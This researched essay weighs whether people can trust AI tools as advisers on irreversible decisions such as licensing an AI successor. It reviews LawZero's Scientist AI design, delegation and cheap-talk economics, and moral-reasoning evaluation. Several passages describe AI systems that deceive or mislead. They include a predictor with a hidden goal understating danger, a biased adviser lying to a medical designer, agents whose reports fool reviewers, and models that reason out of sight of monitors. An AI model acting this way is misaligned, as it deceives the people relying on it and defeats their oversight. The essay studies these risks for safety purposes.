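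Two features of the Scientist AI's training are meant to keep it from acquiring goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the first one contextualization. An ordinary language model learns to continue human writing, and may pick up human drives from it. The Scientist AI would learn to explain the writing instead. If a company wrote that its settlers obey the law, the training data would record as fact only that the company *wrote* this, and the system would have to estimate whether it is true.

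This also makes repetition less persuasive. Suppose the chance that the settlers obey the law is 50%, and that the company would certainly say they do if it were true, and 90% of the time if it were false. Its statement should raise the chance only to 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 53%, and a thousand copies of its press release should raise it no further. An inspector who would say so 95% of the time if it were true and 10% if it were false should raise the chance from 50% to about 90%.

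The second feature is *consequence invariance*. Training rewards the system for fitting a fixed set of data and never for what happens after someone reads its answers. If an answer calms the members or wins a vote, that has no effect on training, so the system has no incentive to learn to produce such results.

*AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold, separate from the predictor, that receives the goal, does any planning and proposes actions. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the predictor to estimate the chance that releasing it would cause harm. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the procedure works and a 30% chance that telling the user would lead to harm. The scaffold withholds the answer because of the second estimate.

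### What LawZero has shown so far

LawZero has published a detailed design and a mathematical safety argument, but not a working Scientist AI. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualization must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm for it. In July 2026 LawZero announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing power to train and test the core components. In September LawZero announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany.

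In late November, LawZero's research page included no trained Scientist AI, though it did include an experiment showing that some existing language models can detect when researchers disturb their internal activity. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, so an assembly voting now could not use a Scientist AI.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

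The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that bounded tools will lose out to agents for two reasons. Agents are more useful because they can act without waiting for a person. For example, a trading program that needed human approval for every trade would lose to one that didn't. Agents can also become more intelligent because they can choose which data to study, which experiments to run and how long to think, while a tool has to work with whatever people give it.

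One reply is that the whole system can act while the predictor inside it remains neutral, which is how the Scientist AI's scaffold is supposed to work. But showing that the predictor is safe does not show that a system built around it is safe. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) acknowledges this and describes agentic extensions as a current research direction. This research gives Gwern's prediction some support, although LawZero's design keeps the agency in code that people can inspect.

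The assembly is not trading against anyone, so it can use a slow tool, but the point about intelligence is harder to dismiss. Suppose a tool that reads only the files members select finds 30 of 50 planted violations, while one that chooses its own files finds 49. Members would have good reason to let it choose, and later perhaps to let it question the settlers directly or run experiments on them. Each step might improve the answers, but it would also give the tool powers it did not have when the staff tested it.

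### Predictions that change what they predict

A tool that only makes predictions can still influence events if people act on those predictions. LawZero gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who has to predict how Brazil will do in the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting defeat and playing badly.

The incentive can arise without any wish to do harm. Suppose members ask whether the trial settlement's bank will fail. If the tool publishes a 5% risk, depositors stay calm and the risk is indeed 5%. If it publishes 98%, they rush to withdraw their money and the risk becomes 98%. Both forecasts are accurate. One common way to score forecasts takes the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The average penalty for an accurate forecast q is then

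q × (1 − q)

That is 0.0475 for the calm forecast and 0.0196 for the alarming one. A lower score is better, so if the tool's designers trained it on how its published forecasts turned out, they would be training it to cause the run on the bank.

Consequence invariance removes this incentive, because what later happens to the bank plays no part in the training that produced the forecast. The predictor would instead answer hypothetical questions, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the tool publishes 5%. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. Even with accurate answers, someone has to choose which of the two forecasts to publish. Bengio and colleagues leave that choice to explicit rules in the scaffold, which people can audit. Whoever writes those rules is deciding which future is better, because the choice can't be made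 on accuracy.

### Goals that arise inside a predictor

Another objection is that a predictor might acquire goals that nobody rewarded. Training keeps any system that predicts well, so one with a hidden goal could predict well until a false answer would serve that goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that serious harm would usually take many coordinated errors. To hide a planned attack, for example, a predictor might have to understate the danger in a hundred related answers while keeping them consistent. They argue that among predictors that fit the training data equally well, very few would make just this pattern of errors, and that consequence-invariant training has no reason to seek those few out. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

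chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of performance, before training makes some more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

Those two figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The proof shows that the danger is small if C × R is small, but the reasons for expecting C × R to be small are informal. If the habits of thought that make a system good at prediction also tend to produce goals, C × R could be large. The paper also acknowledges that a predictor might have beliefs it cannot put into words, which nobody could inspect by reading its explanations. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions, and their results would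 give the assembly much better grounds for trust than the proof can by itself.

### What limits remove and what they leave

Strict limits on a tool's actions greatly reduce how much members need to trust it not to seize power. If it can only display text and forgets everything after each answer, it has few ways to gain control, whatever its motives. Members would still have to trust the people who maintain the limits. Displaying text is also an action, so members would have to watch how the tool influences their thinking.

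A tool without goals would also remove the worry that it might favour AI successors for reasons of its own. If having no goals cut the chance of this from the earlier 20% to 1%, a "yes" from the tool would leave the members about 94% sure of the successor instead of 80%. That is a large improvement, but well short of 99%, because the tool would still make ordinary mistakes.

Some of those mistakes could be in the same direction. Suppose companies ran 100 trial settlements and 50 failed, but they published reports on all the successes and only ten of the failures. An honest predictor that took the published record at face value would estimate the success rate at 50 in 60, or 83%. It could correct for the missing reports only if its data gave some sign that they were missing. Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has curated the data to mislead, and their guarantee does not cover honest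 mistakes caused by too little data. LawZero says the Scientist AI is not a sycophant, a schemer or a saint, and it is not all-knowing either.

Accurate answers can also give an unbalanced picture. If members ask fifty questions about the benefits of the licence and two about its risks, a predictor with no goals will answer all fifty-two and has no reason to point out what they forgot to ask. An AI adviser that cared about the quality of the decision might point out those omissions, but then members would have to trust its goals.

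Carlsmith's reason for tolerating error also does not fully apply to the assembly. He can accept an AI that behaves strangely in an unfamiliar situation as long as it does not seek power, because people can usually discard a bad answer and try again. But the assembly's members will not get another try if they believe a mistaken "yes" to the licence.

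## Can advice require as much alignment as control?

Economists have studied whether a manager who knows less than an employee should ask for advice or let the employee decide. In the standard model, the manager should let the employee decide whenever the employee's advice would be of any use. The assembly's choice between an adviser and a successor is similar, so the model gives some reason to doubt that an adviser's goals can safely differ more from the members' own, even though the assembly can ignore an adviser but not a successor.

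### An adviser whose claims nobody can check

The model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). An expert knows a fact and sends a message about it to a decision-maker, who then acts. Economists call this *cheap talk*, because sending a message doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and the decision-maker cannot check the message. The expert and the decision-maker want somewhat different things, and each knows what the other wants.

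Suppose the assembly must choose the size of the first fleet, on a scale from 0 (no ships) to 1 (as many as Earth can build). The best size depends on conditions that the tool understands and the members do not. As far as the members know, the best size is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. Their loss is the square of the distance between the size they choose and the best one. The tool's goal is a fleet larger than the best one by a fixed amount b, its *bias*, which is 0.1 in this example.

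If the members believed every report, the tool would add 0.1 to the true figure. Members who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the tool would add 0.2, and so on. Precise reports are therefore worthless, but vague ones can be credible. Suppose the tool reports only "small" or "large", and the members take "small" to mean below 0.5. They would choose 0.25 after "small" and 0.75 after "large". But if the best size were 0.45, the tool's target would be 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it would report "large".

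The two words are credible only if the dividing line is at 0.3. The members then choose 0.15 or 0.65. When the best size is exactly 0.3, the tool's target is 0.4, which is equally far from both choices, so it has no reason to misreport on either side of the line.

With more messages, each has to cover a range 4b wider than the one below it, as Wolitzky (2024) derives in *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course. If b is 0.1, three messages would not fit, because even if the lowest range had no width, the other two would need 0.4 and 0.8, which total more than 1. In general, N messages are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. Once b reaches 0.25, only one message is possible, so the tool's advice carries no information.

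### When handing over the choice beats asking

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared asking such an expert with letting the expert choose. If the members let the tool choose, every fleet is too large by b, and they lose b². If they ask for advice, their average loss is

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

| Bias b | Messages N | Loss with advice | Loss with delegation |
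|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

With advice, the fleet is the right size on average but often far off in a particular case, while with delegation it is always slightly too large. At a bias of 0.1, the vagueness of the advice harms the members three times as much as the bias would under delegation.

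When the bias b is 0.25 or more, the members learn nothing from the tool and can only choose 0.5, which loses 0.083 on average. Delegation loses less than that until b reaches about 0.289. So if b is between 0.25 and about 0.289, the tool is too misaligned to be useful as an adviser, yet the members should let it choose the fleet.

Dessein's general result is that people should delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to their own uncertainty. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, restate the comparison by saying that delegation is better if the squared conflict of interest, b², is smaller than the average uncertainty (variance) that remains after the advice.

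The members could let the tool choose but keep a veto. Dessein finds that a veto usually leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating without one, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who faces a veto has a reason to propose whatever will be approved, even if another choice would fit the facts better.

A limit set in advance works better. Foerster and Habermacher cite an older result showing that the members should let the tool choose any size up to 1 − b. At a bias of 0.1, this cap reduces the loss from 0.010 to 0.0087. At 0.3, it reduces the loss from 0.090 to 0.054, so limited control is better than deciding without the tool, even though full control is not.

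### Yes-or-no decisions

The licence is a different kind of choice because the assembly can only grant or refuse it. *Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2014) studies yes-or-no decisions like this, such as whether a bank should approve a loan when the loan officer who recommends it earns a bonus on completion. In the paper's model, if the expert's advice is worth following at all, following it gives the same outcome as letting the expert decide.

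With the earlier figures, a good handover gains 1 and a bad one loses 99, so the members want to be 99% sure that a handover would be good. The tool assigns the same loss to a bad handover but values a good one at 2, so it will recommend the licence once it is about 98% sure (99 ÷ 101). Suppose the evidence, fully understood, is equally likely to justify any level of confidence from 0% to 100%. When the tool recommends the licence, its confidence is then between about 98% and 100%, and just over 99% on average. The members should therefore follow the recommendation even though they know the tool is biased, and the outcome is the same as if the tool had held the vote.

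If the tool values a good handover at 3, it will recommend the licence at about 97% or above, and a "yes" means 98.5% on average. The members should then refuse the licence whatever the tool recommends. Keeping the vote does protect them here, because a tool with the power to grant the licence would sometimes grant it on evidence too weak to justify the risk.

In this model, a tool needs exactly as much alignment to give useful advice as to make the decision. The members' vote protects them only from a tool so biased that they should ignore it, like the partial tool that always recommended the licence.

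Advice works better here than in the fleet example because the tool can't exaggerate as much. It can report "yes" on slightly weaker evidence than the members would require, but it cannot make a "yes" any larger, so a vaguer message would not benefit it. If the assembly could also limit the number of ships, the choice would be more like the fleet example, and advice could become less precise again.

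All this assumes that the members know nothing relevant. Garfagnini and colleagues find that advice is better than delegation when the members have their own evidence, because they can follow the tool when that evidence is mixed and overrule the tool when it is strong. This is another reason to keep human investigators.

Requiring separate "yes" votes from both the tool and the members does worse in the model than either advice or delegation, even though it seems safer. The tool's vote would matter only when the members also voted "yes", so the tool would have less reason to be careful.

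People who keep the power to decide can also influence what the expert learns. *Information, Authority, and Smooth Communication in Organizations* (Deimen and Szalay, 2015) describes a carmaker whose American division researches a new model while its European division chooses the design. If headquarters focuses the research enough on European tastes, the Americans' honest conclusion is also the best guide for the Europeans, and advice and delegation have the same outcome. This works only if the divisions' tastes don't already differ systematically, so it doesn't apply to a tool that is always biased toward more ships.

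Advice can be better than delegation when the expert chooses what to learn. Deimen and Szalay (2017) find that an expert with full control learns only what serves its own choice. An expert who has to persuade someone else may have a reason to gather evidence equally useful to itself and that person.

### What the model assumes

Dessein's result depends on small differences in goals causing only small losses. The loss is the square of the distance, so a bias of 0.1 leads to a loss of only 0.01, and the tool cannot do more harm than that. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks, a successor with slightly wrong values could lose nearly everything.

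His result also concerns a single decision. The tool that chooses the fleet doesn't choose the settlers' laws, whereas a successor would decide everything that came afterwards. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, someone should be willing to delegate *every* decision to an agent only if, on learning its beliefs and values, they would come to share its preferences between any two actions. That is close to perfect alignment, but delegating one type of decision can make sense with much less.

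They give the example of a person who has no idea whether it will rain and a forecaster who is far too cautious. The forecaster gives either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain, but the person believes that "60%" always means rain and "40%" always means none. Suppose a ticket costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. The person should let the forecaster decide whether to buy it, because the forecaster will buy only when rain is coming. If the ticket costs 90 cents, the forecaster will never buy it, even though the person would want to after hearing "60%". The person still loses nothing by delegating, since they would not have bought at that price on their own knowledge. So it makes sense for the person to delegate any bet on rain to the forecaster, even though they do not share the forecaster's judgement.

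Herrmann and colleagues add that a more capable agent, such as a successor, faces different decisions than a person would, because it has options the person lacks. So although Dessein's result shows that advice on one question can need more alignment than control of that question, it does not show that advice on the licence needs as much alignment as control of the future.

The models also assume that the decision-maker knows the expert's bias, an assumption Herrmann and colleagues call unrealistic for AI systems. Suppose the tool has a 90% chance of no bias and a 10% chance of a bias of 0.5. Its average bias is 0.05. With a known bias of that size, delegation would lose 0.05², or 0.0025, but the expected loss here is 0.1 × 0.5², or 0.025, ten times as much. Uncertainty about bias therefore weakens the case for delegating.

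People may also misjudge the bias. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, a 2025 laboratory study, examines people's mistaken assumptions that an AI will choose as people generally would or as they themselves would. Either assumption can make delegation look safer than it is. If the members estimate a bias of 0.3 as 0.15, they would expect delegation to lose 0.0225, but it would lose 0.09, which is worse than deciding without the tool.

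An adviser with unknown goals can do harm even when people make every decision themselves and check its claims against what they know. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a designer of medical decisions who knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment. Each correct decision counts as 1 and each wrong one as −1. An AI reports how the need for treatment relates to a new attribute that 40% of patients have.

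In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer gains 0.4 per patient. In the worst case, the facts are the same, but the AI claims that two thirds of the larger group, those without the attribute, need treatment and that nobody in the smaller group does. Two thirds of 60% is 40%, so the lie matches the known total. The designer treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and loses 0.6 per patient. The designer would have lost nothing without the AI, because they would have treated nobody.

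Fudenberg and Liang's remedy is to limit how many patients the AI's report can affect. If 25% of patients need treatment and the AI learns only an attribute that separates 1% of them from the rest, it can cause wrong treatment for at most that 1%. The assembly could use this method for thousands of small decisions about a trial settlement, but not for the licence, where a single recommendation could affect the whole future.

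Finally, theories of delegation were developed for organizations that continue to operate after a mistake. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), these theories all assume that the organization "ultimately sets and can revise its own decision boundaries". A manager who discovers that an employee is biased can restrict the employee's authority next time, but the assembly cannot make that kind of correction once the ships have left.

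### Honesty as a substitute for shared goals

Cheap talk is vague because the expert can lie at no cost. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, keeps the same conflict of interest but makes lying costly. The cost might be a fine, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. In his main example, it is

k × (size of the lie)²

where k measures how costly lying is. The expert still exaggerates, but the decision-maker can work out by how much and correct for it.

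Suppose the tool has a bias of 0.1 and k is 1. Kartik's formulas imply that the members can work out the best fleet size exactly whenever it is below about 0.86. Above that, the tool always claims the maximum, so the members learn only that the best size is in that range. Their average loss is about 0.0002, compared with 0.010 for delegation and 0.031 for cheap talk. Kartik's calculations show that advice beats delegation at every level of bias once k is at least ¼.

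Honesty also keeps advice useful across much larger differences in goals. Cheap talk is useless once b reaches 0.25, but with costly lying, advice can carry some information until b reaches k + 0.25. If k is 1, that limit is 1.25, more than the entire scale of fleet sizes. A tool whose goal is always the largest possible fleet could still give the members useful information.

So an adviser can need less alignment than a decision-maker, provided it is reluctant to lie. This is a narrower requirement than good values, but the assembly still needs evidence that the adviser meets it. A fine might deter a company that expects to stay in business on Earth from lying, but it would not deter a tool that cared only about launching the ships. Such a tool would have to be unwilling to lie even when it could get away with it, which is the kind of honesty Carlsmith hopes to build into AI.

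Other models rule out lying. Kartik discusses work in which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately considered experts who can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. Suppose the tool has a safety report that scores the settlers from 0 to 100, and its goal is always to make the members think the score is as high as possible. If the score is 100, it will show them the report. If it stays silent, they can infer that the score is at most 99, so a tool with a 99 will show its report too. The same reasoning applies to each lower score, until silence implies the worst possible score. Economists call this *unravelling*, and it works however much the tool's goals differ from the members'.

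But it needs sceptical members who know that the report exists. If the tool might have found nothing, members can't tell whether it is silent for that reason or because it is withholding a bad report. The assembly could make withholding harder by requiring the settlers to publish certain records on fixed dates, so that any gap would be obvious. Arguments that the members can check step by step help in the same way.

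### Advisers with different goals

The members could also consult several advisers whose goals differ. In 1977 the US House of Representatives had to weigh the effects of the Clean Air Act on health and jobs. Environmental groups supplied most of the information about health, and the car industry most of the information about unemployment. The House could learn from both, even though neither fully shared its goals.

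Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proves that when a decision has several dimensions, consulting more than one expert can reveal everything they know, even if their conflict with the decision-maker is arbitrarily large. Suppose the assembly must set both the size of the fleet and the budget for safety inspections. One adviser is biased only toward too many ships and the other only toward too many inspections, so the members can ask the first about inspections and the second about ships. Battaglini's 1999 draft shows that this approach can also work when each adviser is biased about both subjects, as long as the two biases do not lie along the same line. For each adviser, the members can then find a combination of ships and inspections on which it has no reason to mislead them.

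Two copies of the same AI would not help, because they would have the same biases. The draft also shows that if there is only one dimension, two experts will no longer be fully honest once each has even a tiny chance of being mistaken. The method would also fail if the advisers made a secret deal. The licence has many dimensions, from engineering to the treatment of new minds, but every AI adviser might be biased towards giving AI more power on all of them.

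*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to competing AI providers. In one example, a doctor has several AI assistants, each of which wants good treatment but also favours the drugs of the company behind it. If every company has an assistant, averaging the assistants' goals cancels the biases. The more general requirement is that some weighted mixture of the AIs' goals comes close to the user's.

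They prove that, under this condition, competition can give the user nearly the same result as a perfectly aligned AI would. In one version, the user tests all the AIs and then uses only the best. An AI that misleads the user risks losing to a rival, so competition improves the advice even if no AI shares the user's goals.

They also tested whether a suitable mixture is likely to exist. They prompted a language model to stand in for a person judging 1,000 ethical scenarios, then used 100 rewordings of that prompt to stand in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best mixture matched the simulated person's judgements considerably better than any single AI did. They found similar results with film ratings and survey answers from real people.

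In the fleet example, advisers with biases of +0.1 and −0.2 would satisfy the condition, because the biases cancel if the first adviser counts twice as much as the second. Advisers with biases of +0.1, +0.2 and +0.3 would not, because no weighted average of positive numbers is zero. If every available AI favours AI succession, the assembly needs at least one capable adviser that leans the other way. The version in which the user tests the AIs also assumes that the user can check the quality of their advice. The assembly's members could do that for engineering questions, but not for a licence that nobody has granted before.

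### How people use biased advice

Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, compared advice with delegation in a laboratory at the University of Amsterdam. They ran 19 sessions with 466 participants in two waves, the first in 2014. Each participant played either a manager or a worker. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in, and either the manager or the worker had to choose project A, B or C.

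In three of the situations, the same project was best for both the manager and the worker. In the fourth, their interests conflicted. Project A gave the manager 120 points and the worker 10, C gave the manager 10 and the worker 120, and B gave each of them 80. The researchers varied how often the players' interests agreed. The manager could either ask for a message and then choose a project, or let the worker choose from the projects the manager allowed.

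| | Interests agree 75% of the time | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who allowed all three projects when they had to delegate | 66% | 14% | 13% |
| Workers who were open about a conflict | 2% | 7% | 12% |
| How informative messages were (0 to 1) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| How much messages influenced managers (0 to 1) | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Managers who kept the decision when they could choose | 63% | 65% | 71% |

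Workers nearly always told the manager the truth when their interests agreed and nearly always misled the manager when their interests conflicted. Their messages still carried more information than the simplest version of the theory predicts, which is none when interests agree only 40% of the time. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof suggest that a few managers believed whatever they heard, which made it worthwhile for workers to keep their messages meaningful.

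Most managers preferred advice to delegation at every level of agreement. When the only alternative was to give the worker a completely free choice, 85% of managers kept the decision when their interests agreed with the worker's 60% of the time, and 94% kept it when they agreed 40% of the time. Managers earned significantly more from advice than from delegation only at the 60% level. At the 40% level, they earned less from either than they would have by ignoring the worker and always choosing A, even though the worker's messages were still fairly informative.

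The workers were people playing for about twenty euros, so the percentages are little evidence of how often an AI would lie. The pattern would still be dangerous for the assembly. The managers faced the conflict situation many times and could learn what workers did in it. But if the tool's interests differ from the members' only on whether AI should succeed humanity, it could honestly answer a thousand questions about engines and trade, and the members could not tell from that record whether it would be honest about the licence.

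## Can a tool be trusted on moral questions that nobody can check?

Even if the members were sure that their tool had no stake in the vote and would never lie to them, they would still need to know whether it was good at the questions on which the vote depends. They couldn't learn that from its record on engines and trade, even if that record were perfect.

A *hard-to-check question* is one for which no experiment, proof or later event reliably shows whether an answer was right. People can easily check whether a rocket can reach its target by launching it, but checking whether a civilization deserves to inherit the future is much harder.

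### Why judging a successor is hard to check

Even if the assembly could look a thousand years ahead and see settlements with ten trillion digital minds, no wars, and citizens who say they are happy, its members still could not tell whether granting the licence had been right. If the settlers were not conscious, nobody would be there to enjoy any of this, and minds that learned to talk from human writing might describe themselves as happy whether or not they were conscious. If they were conscious, the answer to how good their lives were could still depend on which theory of wellbeing the members used.

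Even if the members agreed on how well each settler's life was going, the total view and the critical-level view could imply opposite conclusions about whether the population as a whole was good. And if the settlers had stopped caring more about their friends than about strangers, that might be moral progress of the kind Dale and Saad describe, or a terrible loss.

Parts of these questions can still be checked. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) defines a *conceptual* question as one with no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but on which people can make progress by arguing. Many practical problems mix conceptual questions with ordinary ones. A mathematician can prove that a list of requirements for a voting system is contradictory, but not which requirements make a system fair. A proof checker could confirm that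 the total view ranks ten trillion meagre lives above a billion magnificent ones, but not whether the assembly should accept the total view.

### Extending old concepts to new cases

Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026) describes one of the main jobs of philosophy as working out how concepts apply to unfamiliar cases. People start with judgements about ordinary cases, propose a principle that fits them, and test it on an unfamiliar case. If the result seems wrong, they revise the principle or give up the judgement, and they repeat this until their principles and judgements fit together as well as possible. Philosophers call this state *reflective equilibrium*.

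Carlsmith suspects that this process often has no objectively correct outcome. His example is whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There may be several consistent ways to extend existing moral practice to this case. People could still care a great deal about extending it their way, simply because it is theirs. They may be unable to say what their way is, since it is probably complicated and depends on accidents of human psychology.

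The assembly would face this problem even when asking questions that sound factual. Suppose the trial settlement's government sometimes orders two citizens to merge into a single mind that keeps both sets of memories. Human courts have never had to decide whether a merger kills anyone. The concept of death could be extended so that each merger kills two people, or so that a merger is more like a forced marriage. If the members ask how many citizens the government has put to death and the tool answers "none", it has adopted the second view.

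Carlsmith concludes that AIs must be able to do the kind of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and must be disposed to do that kind rather than another. He expects the capability to arrive eventually without special effort, since an AI that surpasses humans at everything will also know how humans would extend their concepts. He thinks the disposition is the bigger challenge, because an AI can know how humans would reason without reasoning that way itself.

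Trusting the tool therefore requires part of what trusting a successor requires. A successor has to work out what good aims require in situations nobody has met before, and the tool has to do the same to describe the settlement properly. The tool's job is still easier overall, because it does not have to act on its conclusions or behave well for a million years with nobody able to stop it. But if the same training gave the tool and the settlers the same slightly inhuman idea of death, the tool would find nothing to report about the mergers.

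Carlsmith accepts that his earlier argument for tolerating small errors in an AI's concepts is less reassuring here. He thinks that when a question is hard even to classify and a lot depends on the answer, the AI's concepts, and its way of refining them, have to be much closer to ours.

Another problem is who "we" are. Carlsmith admits that different people might extend the same concept differently, even after long reflection, and leaves open whose way an AI should follow. A critical commenter under the essay, evidently Dai, says that philosophers disagree so much that many of their methods must be wrong. In the commenter's view, AI developers would have to impose one tradition on everybody, reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find a compromise, and none of these options is attractive. An assembly that represents all of humanity could consult a tool from each tradition, but it might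 then get several answers about the mergers and have to choose between them itself.

### Most philosophical mistakes are not permanent

Carlsmith does not think people must solve philosophy before they can safely use AI. People often make philosophical mistakes, such as about whether a remark is honest or which beings count as persons, and carry on despite them. A mistake threatens the whole future only if it sends humanity permanently down the wrong path. An AI does not need subtle philosophy to see that it should not kill everyone, and when it is unsure, it can often ask a human.

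He also suggests that less may be at stake as a case becomes stranger. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, but whatever makes the case doubtful probably also makes it matter less. This is more reassuring about a few odd borderline cases than about the settlers, because if they are borderline cases of conscious beings, their entire civilization consists of such cases.

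The licence is also one of his exceptions, because early decisions about space settlement are a case where he thinks people might lock in a wrong answer. He suggests postponing such questions if possible. People would first build AIs that are safe but don't think in an especially human way, and use them to find a better way to handle the philosophy, which might be more human-like AIs, computer emulations of human brains, or a larger role for ordinary human thought. On this advice, the assembly should use its tool for questions where it can survive a mistake and leave the licence until later.

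### Judging the work and judging the worker

If the members cannot compare a moral conclusion with the right one, they can still ask how the tool reached it. In his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes judging an output from judging the process that produced it. For example, a physicist can judge a string theory textbook by reading it, while someone who knows no physics can judge it by asking who wrote and reviewed it.

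Most real judgements combine the two. A detective may believe Bob's alibi because the story is detailed and consistent, but this also depends on believing that Bob could not have invented such a good story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the detail and consistency would be very weak evidence for his alibi.

How far people can rely on an AI's outputs depends on the subject. In some work, a number measures success, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. In most of science, answers are less clear-cut, but experiments and mathematics expose mistakes, and experts have come to agree about a great deal. In what Carlsmith calls *conceptual research*, which includes philosophy, predictions about the far future and some political debate, people can only think and argue, and their disagreements persist. Relativity was an enormous conceptual breakthrough, but it wasn't conceptual research in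 this sense, because people could check Einstein's mathematics and test his predictions.

On moral questions, then, the members would have to rely more on judging the process. One method is to study how a tool's skill carries over from easy questions to hard ones. Suppose the staff can grade moral arguments at the first two levels of difficulty but not at the third. They could train a tool on only the first level and test it on the second. If it did well, that would be some evidence that its skill extends to the third, unless the tool was deliberately misleading them.

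Carlsmith also suggests writing philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes and testing whether people who can't spot the mistakes alone can do so with AI help. The staff could plant fifty faulty arguments, much as they planted fifty violations in the settlement's records. If members found ten of the faults alone and forty with the tool, that would be good evidence that the tool helps to expose fallacies. But people can reach the total view and the critical-level view by valid arguments from different starting points, so this test could not show which view the tool should favour.

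A more direct method is to inspect a system's reasoning or internal activity. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes their reasoning harder to inspect.

### How honest research can mislead

Research agents with no hidden aims could still produce a convincing case for something false. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute make this argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which examines a plan to use AI agents to study whether the next generation of AI is safe. The agents' findings would go into an overall safety assessment, which gives the probability that the next system is not secretly pursuing aims of its own. Bowkis and colleagues think this figure could be disastrously wrong even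 if nobody sabotages the research.

The argument starts from tasks that lack clear standards of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a laboratory test of honesty reveals about behaviour outside the laboratory. When people train agents to win human approval on these tasks, the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in a long report and reviewers catch 80. If training removes exactly those 80, the report will be much better, but it will look perfect to the reviewers even though 20 mistakes remain.

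Agents also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. An agent might save a test in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Agents can write far more than people have time to read carefully, and some of their arguments may eventually be too alien for people to follow.

Even correct findings can add up to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all support the safety of a new system but share a doubtful assumption. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose ten studies test whether the settlers are honest. Each is certain to give a favourable result if they are, and has a 50% chance if they are not. Members who begin at even odds and treat the studies as independent should be 99.9% sure after ten favourable results. But suppose all ten studies rely on the same theory of how AIs acquire their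 characters. There is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case every study would give a favourable result whether or not the settlers were honest. The same ten results should then leave the members only about 91% sure. If a licence required 99% confidence, members who overlooked the shared theory would grant one they should refuse.

Most nineteenth-century physicists made an error of this kind when they believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 eventually changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI safety researchers cannot count on such a correction, because people might release a dangerous system before they discover the error. The assembly would run the same risk with the licence, and there may be no experiment that could reveal an error on the moral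 part of the question.

Bowkis and colleagues see unsolved problems in both leading remedies. People could break a hard question into easier ones, but some of those would still need judgement, and someone would have to combine the answers without treating related evidence as independent. They could instead train agents on a similar task that people can grade, but they would have to grade the hard task to confirm that the skill carried over. Asking an agent to pick the few most important studies would simplify the calculations, but the members would then rely on its choice. Bowkis and colleagues describe a way honest research could fail, but they don't estimate how often it would.

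### Tests of moral and philosophical reasoning

Researchers have tried to measure moral reasoning without assuming that each problem has one right answer. For *MoReBench* (2025), 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for judging how models reason about 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappetizing meal that a friend cooked as a kindness. Models earn credit for reasoning steps such as identifying what is morally relevant or explaining how competing considerations bear on each other. The criteria do not seem to favour particular conclusions, because when experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite answers to 30 of the dilemmas, the two sets scored about the same.

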